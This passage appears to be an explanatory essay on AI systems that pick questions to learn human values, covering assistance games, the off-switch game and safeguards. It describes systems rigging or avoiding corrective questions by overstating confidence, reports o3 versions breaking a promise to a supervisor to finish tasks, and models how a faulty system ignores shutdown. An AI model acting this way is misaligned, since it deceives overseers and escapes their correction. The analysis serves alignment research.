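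*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five affected people's judgements even when it came without a reason. A query that reveals which answer the system expects could therefore influence people even if it contains no argument for that answer.

These experiments tested advice and arguments, not the choice of questions. But a system that decides when to show people an argument could bias the overall result without saying anything false. Suppose half of a group prefers honesty and half prefers kindness, and a counterargument changes the minds of 30% of the people who read it. If the system shows counterarguments only to people who prefer honesty, support for honesty falls from 50% to 35%. If it shows them to both sides, 15% of the group switches in each direction and support stays at 50%. Anyone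 who uses arguments to help people judge difficult questions, as in debate, would need to check for this imbalance.

### Avoiding the questions that would correct it

Suppose a system prefers kindness to honesty, and people would correct this preference if it asked them. Judged by its present values, the correction would make its future behaviour worse. If those values also guided its choice of questions, it would have a reason to ask about something else. A high EPIG score would help it identify which questions to avoid.

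If the selection formula relies on the system's own estimates of its uncertainty, the system could avoid a question by overstating its confidence, without refusing to ask it. The formula would give the same result whether the overconfidence was sincere or the report was false.

Nobody appears to have tested whether language models avoid queries in this way. The closest evidence is about whether they favour the process that grades them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what its grader rewards. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses the two.

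They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

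The researchers found a similar pattern with harmless choices of coding style. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model during training increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Its preferences among the other three changed much less. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on coding tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferred style on short Python tasks from 33 to 86 percentage points.

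This is indirect evidence about query avoidance. None of the models chose questions for people, most of the tasks were short coding problems, and the trend comes from a single training run. A model that wants only a high score might be keen to ask questions, because the answers would help it predict its grader. It might then learn what the grader rewards without adopting the value behind the answers, so they may not affect its behaviour when nobody is grading it. A model that seeks high scores to protect another goal, for example by avoiding retraining, would have more reason to avoid corrective questions. Højmark and colleagues did not distinguish between these two motives.

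### Why an uncertain agent might welcome correction

Assistance games are one response to these worries. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. Both therefore gain when the person teaches and the robot learns.

In their office-supplies example, a paperclip is worth *θ* and a staple 1 − *θ*, where *θ* is between 0 and 1. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If all values of *θ* are equally likely, its best choice is 50 of each, which is worth 50. If it first learns which item the person prefers, it can make 90 of that item, which is worth 67.5 on average. The robot has no reason to bias the answer, because its reward depends on what the person actually prefers.

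In 2020, Rohin Shah and colleagues argued that assistance has an advantage over learning a reward function first and acting on it later, because a single policy can decide when to ask and when to act. The child who asked for career advice also learned and acted at the same time, but its reward depended on the answer it obtained. In assistance, the robot's reward depends on a fixed *θ*, which the answer reveals but doesn't change.

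*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calculates how much an agent gains by letting a person stop it. Let *U* be the value of the action it is considering and *π*(*U*) the probability that the person allows an action with that value. If doing nothing is worth 0, the gain from deferring to the person is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

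Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average. Deferring to a person who always decides correctly is worth 6 on average, a gain of 4, because the person prevents every bad outcome.

The gain disappears if the person makes too many mistakes. In this example, it falls to 1 when the person is wrong 30% of the time and to zero when they are wrong 40% of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the agent should defer only if the person is wrong less often than the agent would be acting alone. An agent that is 90% sure would therefore not defer to someone who is right 86% of the time, which is how often kidney-study participants gave their usual answer on the hardest comparisons.

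### When the model of the person is wrong

A system can also ignore correction because it misinterprets the answers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a system that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52*θ*. *θ* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. A programming error has a 10% chance of reversing the sign, which would make the system calculate 2 + 52*θ*. It would then take the risky action whatever people told it, because it would calculate that the action is worth either 2 or 54.

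Even perfect information about *θ* would not help the faulty system. It causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5, more than people could gain from all the other cases. A shutdown command does not solve the problem if the system treats it as evidence to weigh against its other beliefs. If the system must always obey the command, people can achieve an average of 0.9 by recommending the safe action and shutting down any system that ignores them. But this protection fails if the system can find a way to act that bypasses the point where people can stop it.

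The equivalent error with queries would be for a system to interpret the sentence "brains matter" correctly but give it the wrong effect on later decisions. More answers would increase the system's confidence in the sentence without correcting its behaviour. People could detect the error only by testing the system's decisions.

Later work relaxes some of the original assumptions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) no longer requires the person to act rationally, but still requires them to know the reward. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies people who are still learning what they want. In its simulations, an assistant helped when it modelled this learning, but could do worse than no assistance when it ignored it.

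*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the deeper objection that an assistance game represents uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one. If somebody's values are incommensurable, there is no *θ* for the system to learn, however many questions it asks.

Assistance games are also still far from how developers train language models. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, presents the first provably efficient algorithms for learning in repeated assistance games. A language model trained on human feedback does not automatically treat its own values as uncertain, so developers can't assume that it will accept correction for the reasons these papers give.

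### Where safeguards can help

The earliest opportunity to steer the answers comes when somebody decides which questions can be asked. If the main system writes the candidate questions, it can leave out a subject, and no selection rule can restore it. Developers can add questions from other models and people who know the field. They can also reserve some places for questions that people want answered regardless of their score, much as Carey's shutdown command had to work regardless of the system's beliefs.

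A separate model or a fixed formula can then choose from the list. This removes the incentive to rig the answers, as long as the selector's reward doesn't depend on the main system's later rewards. It also makes it harder for the main system to avoid questions deliberately, but only if the selector doesn't depend on that system's reports of its confidence. A smaller model could estimate the effects of answers instead, though it might share the main system's blind spots.

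Asking some questions at random limits what any selector can hide, although a random sample will usually miss a rare problem. It also checks the selector. If the answers to the random questions change the model's later judgements more than the answers to the chosen questions do, the selector is either working badly or avoiding certain questions.

How a system is scored affects its incentive to rig the answers. Suppose the child in the career example were scored on its reward minus the best possible reward for whichever career it learned. Becoming a banker would then score 10 − 10 = 0 and becoming a doctor 1 − 1 = 0, so the child would have no reason to prefer the easier career. It would ask the father, because asking the mother carries a penalty. But it would still adopt one parent's view without discovering that the parents disagree.

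Information scores such as EPIG don't favour one answer over another either, and they can give leading questions lower scores if the system accounts for how the wording affects people. Suppose people are equally likely to prefer honesty or kindness, and a neutral question always reveals which. A leading question gets the answer "kindness" from everyone who prefers kindness and from 80% of those who prefer honesty. The neutral question yields 1 bit of information and the leading one only 0.11 bits. A system that did not account for the effect would treat both as equally informative. It would also give a high score to a question that changed people's values unpredictably, because it would treat the change as information about the values they already had.

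The developer should therefore test separately whether the wording is neutral. They can hide the answer the system expects, vary the order of the options, and give different people opposite wordings of the same question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 60% in the share of people who choose an answer, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need nearly 400 people for each wording. That is too many for every query but practical for a template that the system uses thousands of times. Even a neutral question draws attention to one subject rather than another, so the developer should also ask some people the important questions without the system's preceding questions.
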